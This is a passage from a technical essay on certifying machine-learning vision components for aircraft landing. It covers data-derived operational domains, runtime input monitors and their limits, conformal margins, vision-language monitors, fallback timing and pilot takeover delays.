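### Drawing the domain around recorded data

Recorded data might supply some of what people forget. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, build an ODD from records by placing a kernel, a bell-shaped function, on each one. A record is a point whose coordinates are the measured quantities. Its kernel equals 1 at that point and falls towards 0 with distance:

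αᵢ(x) = exp[−½ Σₖ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² / σᵢₖ²]

Here x is the new state, xᵢ is record i, and σᵢₖ is the width of its kernel along quantity k. The widths depend on the spacing of the records. Where records lie close together, the kernels are wide enough to bridge the gaps, while an isolated record gets a narrow kernel. A combined score shows how well all N records support the new state:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

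For example, a state that lies one width from one record and two widths from another gets 0.61 from the first record's kernel and 0.14 from the second's. The combined score is 1 − 0.39 × 0.86, or about 0.66. If the threshold is 0.5, the state belongs to the domain.

Engineers set the threshold with records they held back, so that it excludes no more than a chosen share, such as 10 per cent, of future records of the same kind. If they have examples they know lie outside the domain, the program narrows the most influential kernels until each example scores below a set limit. The finished function can also serve as a monitor in flight, where a falling score can give an early warning.

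The team first tried the method on artificial domains whose boundaries it knew. In one two-dimensional test, it drew between 3 and 10,000 records at random and scored 100,000 other points. It measured how well the scores separated points inside the domain from points outside, on a scale where 1 is best. This measure rose from 0.73 with 5 records to 0.95 with 50 and 0.999 with 10,000.

Another artificial domain consisted of two separate discs. With 1,000 records, the kernel domain and the true domain overlapped on 86 per cent of the total area they covered. A convex hull, the shape a rubber band would take around all the records, reached only 49 per cent because it also enclosed the gap between the discs.

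The kernel method worked less well with sparse data in more dimensions. With 1,000 records in five dimensions and a fixed threshold of 0.5, the kernel domain accepted 86 per cent of the points outside the true domain. Setting the threshold from held-back records largely solved this. In tests on three domains, including the five-dimensional one, this procedure excluded at least 93 per cent of outside points.

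For collision avoidance, the team used 622,110 recorded states from the vertical system and 385,925 from the horizontal one, and compared the resulting kernel domains with ODDs known from earlier research. More than 99 per cent of the test points that the kernel domains accepted lay inside the known ODDs. But with a threshold meant to exclude 10 per cent of future records, the kernel domains accepted only 59 per cent of the test points inside the known vertical ODD and 46 per cent of those inside the horizontal one, because the recorded encounters did not cover the rest. Half of the test points were deliberately chosen close to recorded states, so the kernel domains probably cover a smaller share of each whole ODD.

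The method therefore excludes permitted conditions that are missing from the data, which is cautious but reduces availability. Dangerous conditions that are present in the data stay inside the domain unless someone labels them. Christensen and colleagues say that the domain shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. In one test, they removed all records in which the aircraft were within 300 feet of each other vertically and 8 seconds or less from their closest point of approach. The kernel domain still accepted 4.2 per cent of test points in that region. After they labelled the removed records as outside the domain, the figure fell to 0.55 per cent.

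This caution can fail when a parameter is missing. In the vertical data, the intruder's climb rate was zero in every record. A kernel can't measure distance along a quantity that never varies, so the team dropped climb rate and worked in four dimensions instead of five. The resulting domain gives the same score whether the intruder is flying level or climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, so it includes climbing intruders even though the data contained none.

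A script could flag every recorded quantity that stays constant, and engineers could then add a rule that the intruder must fly level. This method cannot find quantities that nobody recorded. If the turboprop's records contain only position and attitude, an approach past a solar park gets the same score as any other approach with the same position and attitude, no matter how many flights the engineers collect.

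### Experts and simulated failures

Friedrich Werner and colleagues use a more orderly expert analysis in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*. Engineers first describe how people will use the system, then define its operational domain, and then break its functions down until they reach the learned component. They derive the component's ODD from these results, then work out what the ODD implies for the component's design, especially its inputs. The team applied this method to PYCASX, a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress large tables of advice, and reports a more detailed ODD than others had defined for the same task.

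This is reasonable evidence that a structured procedure finds details that other specialists left out. It is also slightly worrying that experts' lists varied in their level of detail even for collision avoidance, a well-studied problem with few inputs. A more detailed list may still be incomplete. In this procedure, new parameters are most likely to come from the written scenarios, which must be clear to people without technical training and include operation outside the design conditions. A pilot who reads one might, for example, mention the solar park.

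Comparing lists could also give a rough estimate of how much is missing. Biologists estimate fish populations by taking two catches and counting the fish that appear in both. If two teams work separately and list 40 and 35 parameters, with 28 on both lists, the same method gives 40 × 35 / 28 = 50 parameters in total. The teams have found 47 between them, so about three are missing from both lists. The estimate assumes that the teams overlook parameters independently. Engineers with similar training probably don't, so the real number of omissions is likely to be higher.

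Simulation can reveal a limit of the domain that no expert suspected. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* (2022) defines the ODD as the conditions in which using the component does not endanger the system, and proposes learning a monitor that predicts from a series of observations whether the system is about to leave those conditions. The learning relies on counterexamples, which generally means that engineers train a monitor on simulated runs, search for runs in which it predicted wrongly, add those to the data and train it again. The component can remain a black box because the procedure uses only its behaviour.

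The case study was about driving, so it is weak evidence of how well the method would work on an aircraft. In principle, a simulator that varies runway width and distance could reveal that the detector fails on narrow, distant runways, even if nobody had suspected that these factors mattered. It could reveal the problem with the solar park only if some simulated airports had one. Engineers could make that more likely by building the scenery from satellite images of real airports, which would include any solar panels there even if nobody had thought of them.

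### Same listed values, different results

Suppose the simulator does include solar parks, but the monitor receives only position and attitude. Some runs will then succeed and others fail with identical readings, and no amount of training will let the monitor distinguish them. This failure is useful to engineers because when two runs match on every listed parameter and only one goes wrong, the cause may be something missing from the list.

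Engineers can look for this pattern by repeating a simulated approach with the same listed values and different scenery. They can also look for it in flight data if the aircraft records its pictures together with an independent position from satellite navigation or a radio aid. Christensen and colleagues quote an EASA objective, SA-02, under which applicants identify the data to record for continuing safety assessment. Suppose the detector makes about one serious error in 1,000 landings at most airports but 40 in 1,000 at one airport, with the same spread of distances, angles and weather. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the engineers know which pictures to examine.

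A single error is much weaker evidence, because networks also fail on ordinary pictures for no identifiable reason. The engineers need several failures with something in common, and a person must still recognise the panels in the pictures. Collecting these failures in flight is safe only while the detector has a minor role, as in the FAA's step-by-step approach.

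## What monitors catch and what they wrongly reject

Until engineers find the missing parameter, protection depends on monitors they built for other conditions. Such a monitor may happen to reject a box wrongly drawn around a solar park, but it may also reject correct boxes. Two experiments, one with a drone and one with a runway detector, show how often each happens.

### Twelve flights over mannequins

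In October 2022, Torens and colleagues flew their drone twelve times over the airfield at Cochstedt in Germany, where mannequins stood in for people. The camera recorded 6,993 images. The team picked 587 at random, drew boxes around the mannequins by hand (684 in all), and compared them with the detector's boxes. A detector's box counted as correct if its overlap with a hand-drawn box was at least half of the total area the two covered together.

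Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of mannequins that it finds.

| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Only those within the ODD's limits on altitude, speed and camera angle | 0.96 | 0.87 |

Over all the images, the detector missed about half of the mannequins. Inside the ODD it missed about one in eight.

This is good evidence that the limits separated easy conditions from hard ones, but the team chose the hard ones itself. Six of the flights were designed to break a limit by a wide margin, by flying at 80 metres, at 10 or 15 metres, at 15 metres per second, or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees. No flight was planned for 55 metres or a tilt of 12 degrees, so the results don't show whether the limits are in the right place. The other six flights were all flown at 5 metres per second with the camera pointing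 straight down, five of them at 40 metres, so the high scores apply to only a small part of the ODD.

Precision and recall also don't measure what is lost by rejecting images. At a recall of 0.51, the detector found about 349 of the 684 mannequins. If it found 87 per cent of those inside the ODD, at most 401 were inside. The ODD rules would therefore discard images containing at least 41 per cent of the mannequins, and the detector probably found some of those.

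The last flight, with tape over the lens, came closest to testing an unanticipated condition. Brightness, saturation and entropy were similar to those on the other flights. The edge measure was at most 0.01 with the tape on and at least 0.1 without it, so any threshold between those values would have separated the two sets of images. This supports adding a monitor that checks the images themselves. But the team knew about the tape and examined the statistics afterwards, and results from one kind of blur are weak evidence about other faults.

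The monitors were not connected to the autopilot. They labelled a video that a person watched on the ground, so the flights did not test whether a rejection would have led to a safe handover.

### Three monitors on one runway detector

Dario and colleagues directly measured the downside of rejection. They trained a small detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways from the public landing dataset LARD, using only images inside the ODD. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, including some images outside the ODD.

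An image counted as wrong if the detector missed the runway or drew a box that did not match it. For a match, the overlap had to reach 0.7 on the scale where the drone team required 0.5. The three measures are all shares of the whole test set:

- safety gain (SG) = images that are wrong and rejected ÷ all images
- residual hazard (RH) = images that are wrong and accepted ÷ all images
- availability cost (AC) = images that are correct and rejected ÷ all images

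Whatever remains is correct and accepted. The three measures also yield a figure that Dario and colleagues don't report, the error rate among accepted images:

RH / (1 − SG − AC)

The last column of the table comes from this formula.

| Monitors | SG | RH | AC | Wrong among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
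| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| ODD and OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

With all three monitors, the share of images that yield a wrong but accepted box falls by almost half, from 0.202 to 0.105. But of the accepted boxes, which an autopilot would receive, 17.7 per cent are still wrong, compared with 20.2 per cent without monitors (last column).

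The residual hazard falls mainly because the monitors together reject 41 per cent of the images. Rejecting the same share at random would cut the residual hazard to 0.120. The monitors do only slightly better than that, and they reject about three correct answers for every wrong one.

The OMS monitor is the most selective. It rejects about 11 per cent of the images, and the detector is wrong on 38 per cent of those, nearly twice its error rate on the whole test set. The detector is wrong on only 22 per cent of the images that the ODD monitor rejects, compared with 20 per cent of the images inside the ODD.

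The ODD limits mattered much more for the drone than they did here, probably in part because the drone team went far beyond its limits, while many of the runway images may have been only slightly outside theirs. It is also reasonable to argue that an aircraft should not use images outside the ODD, even if they turn out to be good, because nobody has evidence about them beforehand. But that argument does not justify the rejections made by the other two monitors, which reject a quarter of the images that the ODD monitor accepts. The detector was right on three-quarters of those rejected images.

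A real product would probably achieve better absolute figures. The detector is the smallest version of its design, the monitors are simple, and the criterion is strict, since a box with an overlap of 0.69 counts as wrong but might do no harm. Judging by its precision (0.869) and recall (0.781), the detector drew no box at all in roughly half of the failures, and software can recognise an empty answer without a monitor. However, the images are synthetic, and real ones might be harder. Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability they achieved is too low for a safety-critical system.

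### Fog, frost and noise

For a second test, the team degraded the same 2,212 images in five ways, each at three strengths: extra brightness, defocus, a blur like frosted glass, fog, and random noise. The recorded position and attitude stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect any of the changes, including fog, which the written ODD excludes.

The table shows some results for the OOD monitor, which checks the four image statistics. The last two columns again come from the published measures.

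| Degradation | Wrong without a monitor | Accepted by the OOD monitor | Wrong among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24.2% | 60.0% | 25.5% |
| Medium fog | 26.1% | 21.4% | 29.0% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 5.3% | about 23% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 80.6% | 40.6% |
| Heavy frosted blur | 40.7% | 28.3% | 43.8% |
| Light noise | 31.9% | 0.2% | too few to say |

Medium frosted blur nearly doubles the detector's error rate but barely changes the monitor's rejection rate, which is 19.4 per cent for blurred images and 19.1 per cent for ordinary ones. The detector is wrong on 31 per cent of the blurred images the monitor rejects, compared with 38.6 per cent of all the blurred images, so its results on the accepted images are slightly less reliable than they would be with no monitor. The tape on the drone's lens removed almost all edges, but this kind of blur apparently has little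 effect on the edge measure.

With light noise, the monitor makes the opposite mistake and rejects practically every image, although the detector is right on 68 per cent of them. An aircraft whose camera had become slightly noisy would fly on its fallback all the time. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such conditions are rare. Whether it is acceptable depends on how long the fault lasts, since a noisy camera, unlike a passing shower, stays noisy until somebody replaces it. With heavy noise, the detector is wrong on 82 per cent of the images, so rejecting all of them is right.

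The OMS monitor is the best of the three on ordinary images but performs poorly on noisy ones. At the heaviest noise level, it rejects only 6 per cent of the wrong answers but 46 per cent of the correct ones. This is probably because it uses the internal values behind each box, and there is no box when noise hides the runway completely.

These results give a rough idea of d, the probability in the risk formula that some monitor rejects a wrong output. On ordinary images, the three monitors together caught 48 per cent of the errors. Under degradation, the OOD monitor caught between 16 per cent (medium frosted blur) and 100 per cent. For a condition nobody has thought of, d could be anywhere in that range or below it. All five degradations change the whole image, and neither experiment added an unfamiliar object such as a solar park.

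### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Better OOD monitors would reduce some of these errors, but even a perfect one would leave others. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues tested this in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), using networks that classify small photographs. They mixed ordinary test images with unusual ones: objects from classes the networks had never learned, images with altered brightness or blur, and images doctored to fool the networks. Because they knew which images were which, they could simulate a monitor that rejected every unusual image and accepted every ordinary one.

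This ideal monitor still missed some errors, because the networks also failed on ordinary images. It did best when the unusual images contained objects from unknown classes, but even then it missed more than 7 per cent of the errors in over half of the experiments.

A monitor can reject many correct answers. One network classified 93.7 per cent of the original photographs correctly, and 80.4 per cent of the same photographs at twice the brightness. A monitor that rejects all the brightened photographs as unusual discards about four correct answers for every wrong one. Whether the photographs count as unusual is a matter of opinion, because brightness varies continuously and has no natural cutoff for "normal".

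Guérin and colleagues conclude that engineers should judge a monitor by how many of the network's errors it catches. They compared six monitors in 54 experiments and found that the monitors ranked differently on detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) images than on detecting errors. A high published OOD detection score is therefore a poor reason to put a monitor on an aircraft. They also found that fitting a simple box monitor only to images that the network classified correctly raised the average share of errors caught from 75 to 77 per cent, with almost no change in false alarms.

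A classifier that has learned only cats and dogs can't label a frog correctly, so rejecting the frog loses no correct answers. A runway detector, however, may well find the runway in a picture that also contains something unfamiliar, such as a solar park. Even a monitor that recognised every new object beside a runway would therefore reject some correct boxes.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more direct check. Researchers first identify the internal features the network relies on for its answer. In flight, the monitor discards an answer if those features are absent, even when the image looks normal and the output appears confident. This could catch a confident answer that isn't based on relevant features, but it might miss the solar park, because rows of panels could activate the same features as a runway.

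### Why every monitor has a blind spot

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no statistic can detect every kind of new picture. A monitor reduces each picture to a score and rejects it if the score is abnormal. Many different pictures share the same score, so a collection of new pictures could have scores distributed exactly like those of the training pictures. The monitor would then reject the new pictures as often as it rejects ordinary ones, which is no better than guessing. The proof holds even if the monitor has perfect knowledge of the training distribution.

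Suppose a mechanic refits the turboprop's camera upside down. Turning a picture upside down does not change its brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges. If a monitor based on those four statistics rejects 4 per cent of normal pictures, it also rejects 4 per cent of the upside-down ones. Adding a statistic that compares the top half of the picture with the bottom half would expose the mistake at once, but the new monitor would miss some other kind of change.

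The theorem does not show that the blind spot contains anything an aircraft will meet. Many of the collections that defeat a given monitor may be meaningless patterns. But real failures of this sort do occur. Zhang and colleagues describe image models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles that assign higher probability to photographs of house numbers than to the training photographs. A monitor based on those probabilities does worse than chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors in the models' estimates and not to the theorem, so better models could help. They also argue that anyone who analyses a monitor has to specify which kinds of novelty it should detect. Nobody can do this for unanticipated conditions.

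*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows a limit on training a detector using only ordinary examples. If novel inputs can look the same as ordinary ones, no training procedure can get arbitrarily close to the best possible detector for every kind of novelty, however many ordinary examples it uses. For instance, a picture of a disused runway with its markings still in place could equally be a picture of an open runway, so more training pictures would not help.

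Fang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, detectors of limited complexity can fail to learn to separate novel inputs from ordinary ones, even when the two never look the same. They also find that detection is learnable for images when the new pictures differ clearly from the training pictures in both content and style. A picture taken inside a hangar would probably meet that condition, but a picture taken on approach with a solar park in one corner probably would not. Fang and colleagues advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

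Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider these results too pessimistic because detection works reasonably well in practice. They relax the definition of learning, which roughly means that the amount of training data required can depend on the case, instead of one amount having to suffice for every kind of novelty. Several of the negative results then become positive. This answers the claim that detection is impossible in principle, but it is less useful to the engineers of the turboprop, who don't know which case they are in and so can't tell whether they have enough data.

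Testing has a related limit. Engineers can measure a monitor's false alarm rate because they have plenty of ordinary data, but they can't measure its detection rate in absolute terms because nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the component's scope (*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, 2022). Published detection rates therefore apply only to the anomalies tested. For example, *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* (2025) reports that a system combining 44 rules with five learned detectors that vote caught over 99 per cent of anomalies caused by heavy wind and various sensor faults, but the researchers had simulated only faults they had thought of.

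### A guarantee for the edges of the box

Conformal prediction enlarges every bounding box by a margin that comes with a statistical guarantee, so it doesn't have to define what counts as unusual or reject doubtful boxes. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies it to two families of runway detector. The box should contain the whole runway because the next stage of the landing system crops the picture to the box and looks for the runway's four corners. If fewer than three corners are visible, the calculated position becomes unreliable.

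Suppose engineers want the whole runway inside the box at least 90 per cent of the time. They divide the permitted 10 per cent failure rate equally among the box's four sides, 2.5 per cent each. They then run the detector on, say, 999 calibration images not used in training, and record how far the left side of each box falls short of the runway's true edge. They sort these shortfalls and take the 975th smallest. If it is 6 pixels, the system moves the left side of every future box outwards by 6 pixels. They do the same for the other three sides.

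The guarantee follows from counting. If a new image is of the same kind as the other 999, its shortfall is equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking of 1,000. The chance that it ranks above 975th, and so exceeds the margin, is at most 25 in 1,000, or 2.5 per cent. Across all four sides, the chance that any shortfall exceeds its margin is at most 10 per cent. This argument doesn't require understanding the network or assuming a particular distribution of errors.

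The counting requires exchangeability, which means that the new image could swap places with any calibration image without changing the probabilities. An unanticipated condition breaks this assumption. If haze hides the far end of the runway and the detector cuts 20 pixels off every box, a 6-pixel margin fails every time. The crew gets no warning, because the margin is the same for every image. Scaling the margin with the size of the box would not reveal the haze either. Robust variants tolerate disturbances, but they generally require knowing in advance how large the disturbance can be.

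Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee holds only on average across all pictures. If one picture in 200 shows an airport with a solar park, both in calibration and in service, the system could fail at every such airport and still meet its 90 per cent guarantee. The guarantee also applies only to boxes that match a runway. If the detector draws its box around the solar panels instead, the margin slightly enlarges that box but doesn't correct the mistake.

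Stronger guarantees need more data, and limiting failures to one in 100,000 with this method takes at least 399,999 calibration images. Zouzou and colleagues point out that larger boxes make the later stages less precise, and they propose a measure that scores a detector highly only if its enlarged boxes still fit closely. The method is a sound way to describe a detector's accuracy in known conditions, but it adds little in unknown ones.

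### Models that can name a solar panel

A vision-language model is a neural network trained on images and text together, so that it can describe a picture or answer questions about it. Because its training covers far more than airport approaches, it can recognise a solar park even if the runway detector's training images contain none and no engineer has listed one. This makes it the most promising candidate for catching conditions that nobody anticipated. It is also partly independent of the detector, because it does not share the detector's training data.

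Besides recognising the panels, the model has to predict whether they will mislead this particular detector. Most approaches show something unusual, such as a new hangar, a flooded field or a fairground, and nearly all of it is harmless. A monitor that rejects every unfamiliar scene would greatly reduce availability, for the reason Guérin and colleagues give.

The best detection figures come from ships. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a monitor that compares each camera image with earlier experience and raises an alarm if it finds nothing similar enough. It detected every hazard in the test and wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of ordinary images, but the test was small and used hazards edited into real photographs. The monitor checks one image every one to two seconds, so it would raise a false alarm every 25 to 50 seconds if the checks were independent. The turboprop's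 last 3 nautical miles take about 90 seconds, enough for two to four false alarms.

In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) got a model with seven billion parameters to answer in about half a second, some 50 times faster than the unoptimised version, partly by storing the model's numbers with less precision. With one lower-precision format, the share of hazards detected fell to 10.6 per cent. Engineers who shrink a model to fit an aircraft's computer would therefore have to test the shrunken version.

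One study, *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025), did include an aircraft. It used reasoning models as safety monitors, with one prompt written for a drone serving as an air taxi. Asking the models during operation whether a scene was safe gave poor accuracy and took over 50 times as long as the paper's proposed method. In the prompt for a walking robot, the model received a list of objects from the robot's own detector instead of the image, so an object the detector missed would never reach the monitor.

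None of these tests measured detection, false alarms and delay together on an aircraft in flight. The closest figures on delay come from *Vision-Language Models as copilots for Autonomous UAV Navigation* (2026), which used models to help steer a simulated drone, not to detect anomalies. The most reliable model, Llama 3.2 Vision, took 5.67 seconds on average to answer and 8.36 seconds at worst. The faster models did not guide the drone reliably. Llama 3.2 Vision dates from 2024, and newer models may well do better. At 120 knots, the turboprop covers about 350 metres during the average delay and over 500 during the longest. The simulated drone compensated for the delay by flying back to where it had taken the picture and then turning, which an aircraft on its final approach cannot do.

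## Whether a safe fallback exists in the time left

The vision-language model that helped steer a simulated drone took more than eight seconds to answer at its slowest. Near the ground, an aircraft may have only eight seconds left, and a correct warning does not help if there is no safe way to act on it. The risk formula accounts for this in b, the probability that the fallback fails after a rejection. The made-up example used a fixed b of one in a thousand, but b changes from second to second as the aircraft descends.

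### Eighty-three seconds, then two

Suppose the turboprop flies its approach at 130 knots (67 metres per second), a little faster than before. The detector's ODD begins 3 nautical miles from the runway, about 83 seconds before touchdown, and ends at 0.08 nautical miles, with about 2 seconds left. On a three-degree path, the aircraft descends 3.5 metres every second.

In that time the monitor has to sense the fault, the software has to decide what to do, the aircraft has to switch to the fallback, and the fallback has to recover the situation. For a go-around, in which the aircraft breaks off the landing and climbs away, the height needed is

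w × (t_sense + t_decide + t_switch) + w² / 2a

where w is the rate of descent and a is the upward acceleration in the pull-up. As an example with made-up values, the camera takes ten pictures a second and the monitor waits for three bad ones (0.3 seconds), the software chooses a response in 0.2 seconds, and the autopilot takes 0.5 seconds to switch. That second costs 3.5 metres. A pull-up at 1 metre per second squared costs another 6.1, so the aircraft needs 9.6 metres in all. At 0.08 nautical miles it is less than 8 metres up, and the wheels would touch the ground before it started to climb. If the ground is a runway, a brief touch may do no harm, but if it is a solar park, the aircraft crashes.

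These figures overstate the margin because they leave out the time the engines need to reach full power, any obstacles ahead, and the possibility that a wrong box has already steepened the descent.

In the last two seconds before touchdown, the least bad fallback is probably to continue the landing. Inertial sensors can carry the last accepted position forward, and if the error grows by half a metre per second, the estimate will be only about a metre off at touchdown. But if the network has been tracking the wrong object for the past minute, the inertial sensors will carry the wrong position forward just as smoothly.

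### Climbing away, changing source, hovering

A go-around is especially useful in unanticipated conditions because it works the same way whatever misled the network and doesn't require a view of the runway. But it only delays the landing, and on a second approach to the same airport, the same solar park will be in the detector's field of view.

Switching to another navigation source lets the landing continue if that source is already running and the aircraft is still close to the right path. Suppose the detector's error has put the turboprop 60 metres to one side. One nautical mile out, the aircraft has nearly 28 seconds to move back, at a little over 2 metres per second. At a quarter of a nautical mile, it has 7 seconds and would have to average almost 9 metres per second sideways, then straighten out just above the ground. A radio aid can still reveal the error at that distance, but the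 aircraft has to go around to stay safe.

A drone or an air taxi that can hover has more choices. Torens and colleagues suggest that their air taxi could wait above the landing area for a few seconds while the detector checks it repeatedly. The detector handles up to 15 pictures a second, so it could check up to 60 in four seconds. This helps with intermittent misses, but not if a person's grey coat matches the concrete in every picture. If someone is on the pad, the air taxi breaks off the landing and may fly to another vertiport, a small landing site for such aircraft. Waiting and diverting both use battery power.

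### How long pilots take

Many designs name the pilot as the fallback. The closest evidence on how quickly pilots respond comes from two Federal Aviation Administration studies by Beringer and Harris (1997), in *Automation in General Aviation*. Beringer and Harris put instrument-rated pilots, 29 in the first study and 24 in the second, alone in a simulated light aircraft and made the autopilot or its sensors fail. Some pilots disconnected the autopilot at once. Others fought it or flew along with it while trying to work out what was wrong.

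The last column of the table gives the height the turboprop needs if the average time passes before the pull-up begins.

| Failure and response | Average time | Height needed |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious roll, autopilot disconnected at once | 5.9 s | 27 m |
| Slow roll, disconnected at once | 11.7 s | 47 m |
| Slow nose-up drift, disconnected at once | 17.7 s | 68 m |
| Slow nose-up drift, pilot first overrode the autopilot | 46.2 s | 168 m |
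| Attitude indicator drifts and the autopilot follows it, first diagnosis | 48.8 s | 177 m |

The last row best matches a wrong box around a solar park, because the autopilot is working properly but following a false reading. One pilot took 263 seconds to notice, more than three times as long as the whole approach.

When Beringer and Harris did their study, certification practice allowed pilots three seconds to react after noticing a failure en route but only one second on an approach, on the theory that pilots watch their instruments more closely there. They compared one failure on approach and in a climb and found no significant difference in average response time. A warning also doesn't guarantee a response, since two pilots in the study never heard a steady warning tone, possibly because of high-frequency hearing loss.

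The pilots flew small aircraft, and the studies are nearly thirty years old, so an airline crew with modern displays may well do better. But airline crews can also be slow. Before an AirAsia A320 crashed into the Java Sea, its autopilot disconnected and the aircraft rolled steeply. About nine seconds passed before either pilot tried to take control, according to the magazine Air Facts.

Airline pilots respond much faster when they know a takeover is coming, but not always correctly. In *Leans Illusion in Hexapod Simulator Facilitates Erroneous Responses to Artificial Horizon* (van den Hoed, Landman and colleagues, 2020), 18 airline pilots were distracted with a task on a tablet, heard the autopilot alarm, and then saw an artificial horizon, which they used to level the wings. Correct responses began about 1.9 seconds after the display appeared. Pilots first rolled the wrong way in 6.9 per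 cent of ordinary runs and in 19.4 per cent of runs where the simulator had just tilted in a misleading direction.

Seven of the 18 pilots (38.9 per cent) made a mistake on the first misleading run, and none did on the fourth. A pilot on a real flight is in the same position as a pilot on the first run. Pilots with more than 10,000 hours did no better than those with fewer than 5,000. The mistakes were small, however, adding about 4 degrees of bank on average before the pilot corrected them. An error of that size is harmless at cruising height but much less so at 30 metres.

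Surprise also slows people down. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* describes an experiment in which 18 pilots responded more slowly to unexpected stalls, wind shear and engine failures than to expected ones, and followed the procedures less well. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026), 26 professional pilots sorted spoken numbers into odd and even during simulated emergencies. Pilots who reported being more startled answered more slowly, while surprise by itself was not significantly linked to response time. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a takeover alarm loud enough to startle the pilot could slow the takeover.

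Drivers show similar patterns. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, found that how quickly drivers responded to a steering failure without warning depended on how severe the failure was and how mentally busy they were. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports road tests in which cars correctly detected their limits but requested a takeover only about half a second before leaving the lane. That was too late for drivers, who need about 2.7 seconds on average to respond.

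### Fewer pilots on the flight deck

Manufacturers want one pilot to fly a large airliner alone in cruise while the other sleeps, and perhaps later to have only one pilot for the whole flight. EASA studied both ideas and concluded that, with today's cockpits, nobody can sufficiently demonstrate that cruising with one pilot would be as safe as cruising with two. AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) quotes a similar conclusion about one-pilot crews in general.

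When a problem interrupts one pilot's rest period, the pilot at the controls has to wake and brief the other while dealing with it (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025, *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*). In simulator trials, crews found it hard to work as a team again. The trials did not show that grogginess after waking harmed performance, but they were small, and earlier literature suggests that the grogginess can last up to 35 minutes.

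If one pilot slept during cruise, both would still be at their seats for the last 83 seconds. Having a single pilot for the whole flight would affect the approach directly. EASA lists cross-checks and pilot incapacitation among its main concerns. On the approach, no second pilot would be there to notice a roll in the wrong direction, and if the only pilot had fainted, there would be no fallback even if the detector worked.

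### One cause, two failures

A fallback that works 999 times in 1,000 on ordinary days may work far less often on the days when the aircraft needs it. Suppose the fallback is a pilot looking for the runway, who fails one time in five in fog and one time in 1,000 otherwise. If half of all rejections happen in fog, then b, the chance that the fallback fails after a rejection, is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.001, or about 0.1. This is about a hundred times the failure rate outside fog.

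| Fallback | What it depends on | Possible shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Go-around | engine power, height, a clear path | ice that covers the camera and weakens the climb |
| Satellite navigation | satellite signals | interference, if the monitor also uses the satellite position |
| Radio landing aid | a ground station and a receiver | an electrical fault on the aircraft |
| Pilot | a view outside, or good instruments | fog or low sun |
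| Hovering | battery power, a known position | gusts that tilt the camera and drain the battery |
| Diverting | range, a free landing site | weather that covers both sites |

Satellite interference can lead the aircraft to discard the only guidance it has left. Without a satellite position, the turboprop's ODD monitor can't determine whether the aircraft is inside the ODD, so a cautious design rejects the detector, even if the camera has a perfect view of the runway. If the fallback is a satellite-guided approach, the same interference has already made it unavailable.

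The drone at Cochstedt had a similar dependence on satellite positioning. Its monitor calculated height above ground by subtracting the terrain elevation on a map from the drone's satellite-derived altitude, and it used the satellite position to check that the drone was inside the permitted area. Losing the signal would have disabled both checks. The detector and the monitors also ran on one computer. Torens and colleagues deliberately left independent hardware out of their experiment and say it would need attention for certification.

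Weather can also affect many aircraft at once. Suppose ten air taxis are in the air, each has a one in 100 chance of having its landing rejected, and the city has two spare pads. If the rejections are independent, more than two taxis will need a spare pad about one time in 9,000. But if wet snow makes every detector's monitor reject the landing, all ten will need a spare pad at the same time, and eight won't have one. The taxis probably all carry the same network and monitors, so we should expect rejections to coincide like this. A safety case that considers each flight separately would leave out this risk.

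### Switching back and forth

At ten images a second, the approach from 3 nautical miles produces about 830 images. A monitor that wrongly rejects one image in 100 would give about eight false alarms per approach. If each one triggered the fallback, the aircraft would repeatedly switch guidance sources, and each switch can jolt the controls or leave the crew unsure what is flying the aircraft.

Waiting for three rejections in a row adds a delay of only 0.2 seconds and would greatly reduce false alarms if the errors were independent. The chance of three false alarms in a row would then be one in a million at any given picture, or about one approach in 1,200. But successive pictures look almost the same, so false alarms tend to come in runs. If snow around one airport triggers false alarms, the monitor may reject hundreds of good pictures in a row. The runway experiment, in which three monitors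 together rejected correct answers on 31 per cent of all images, gives little reason to assume that such runs are rare.

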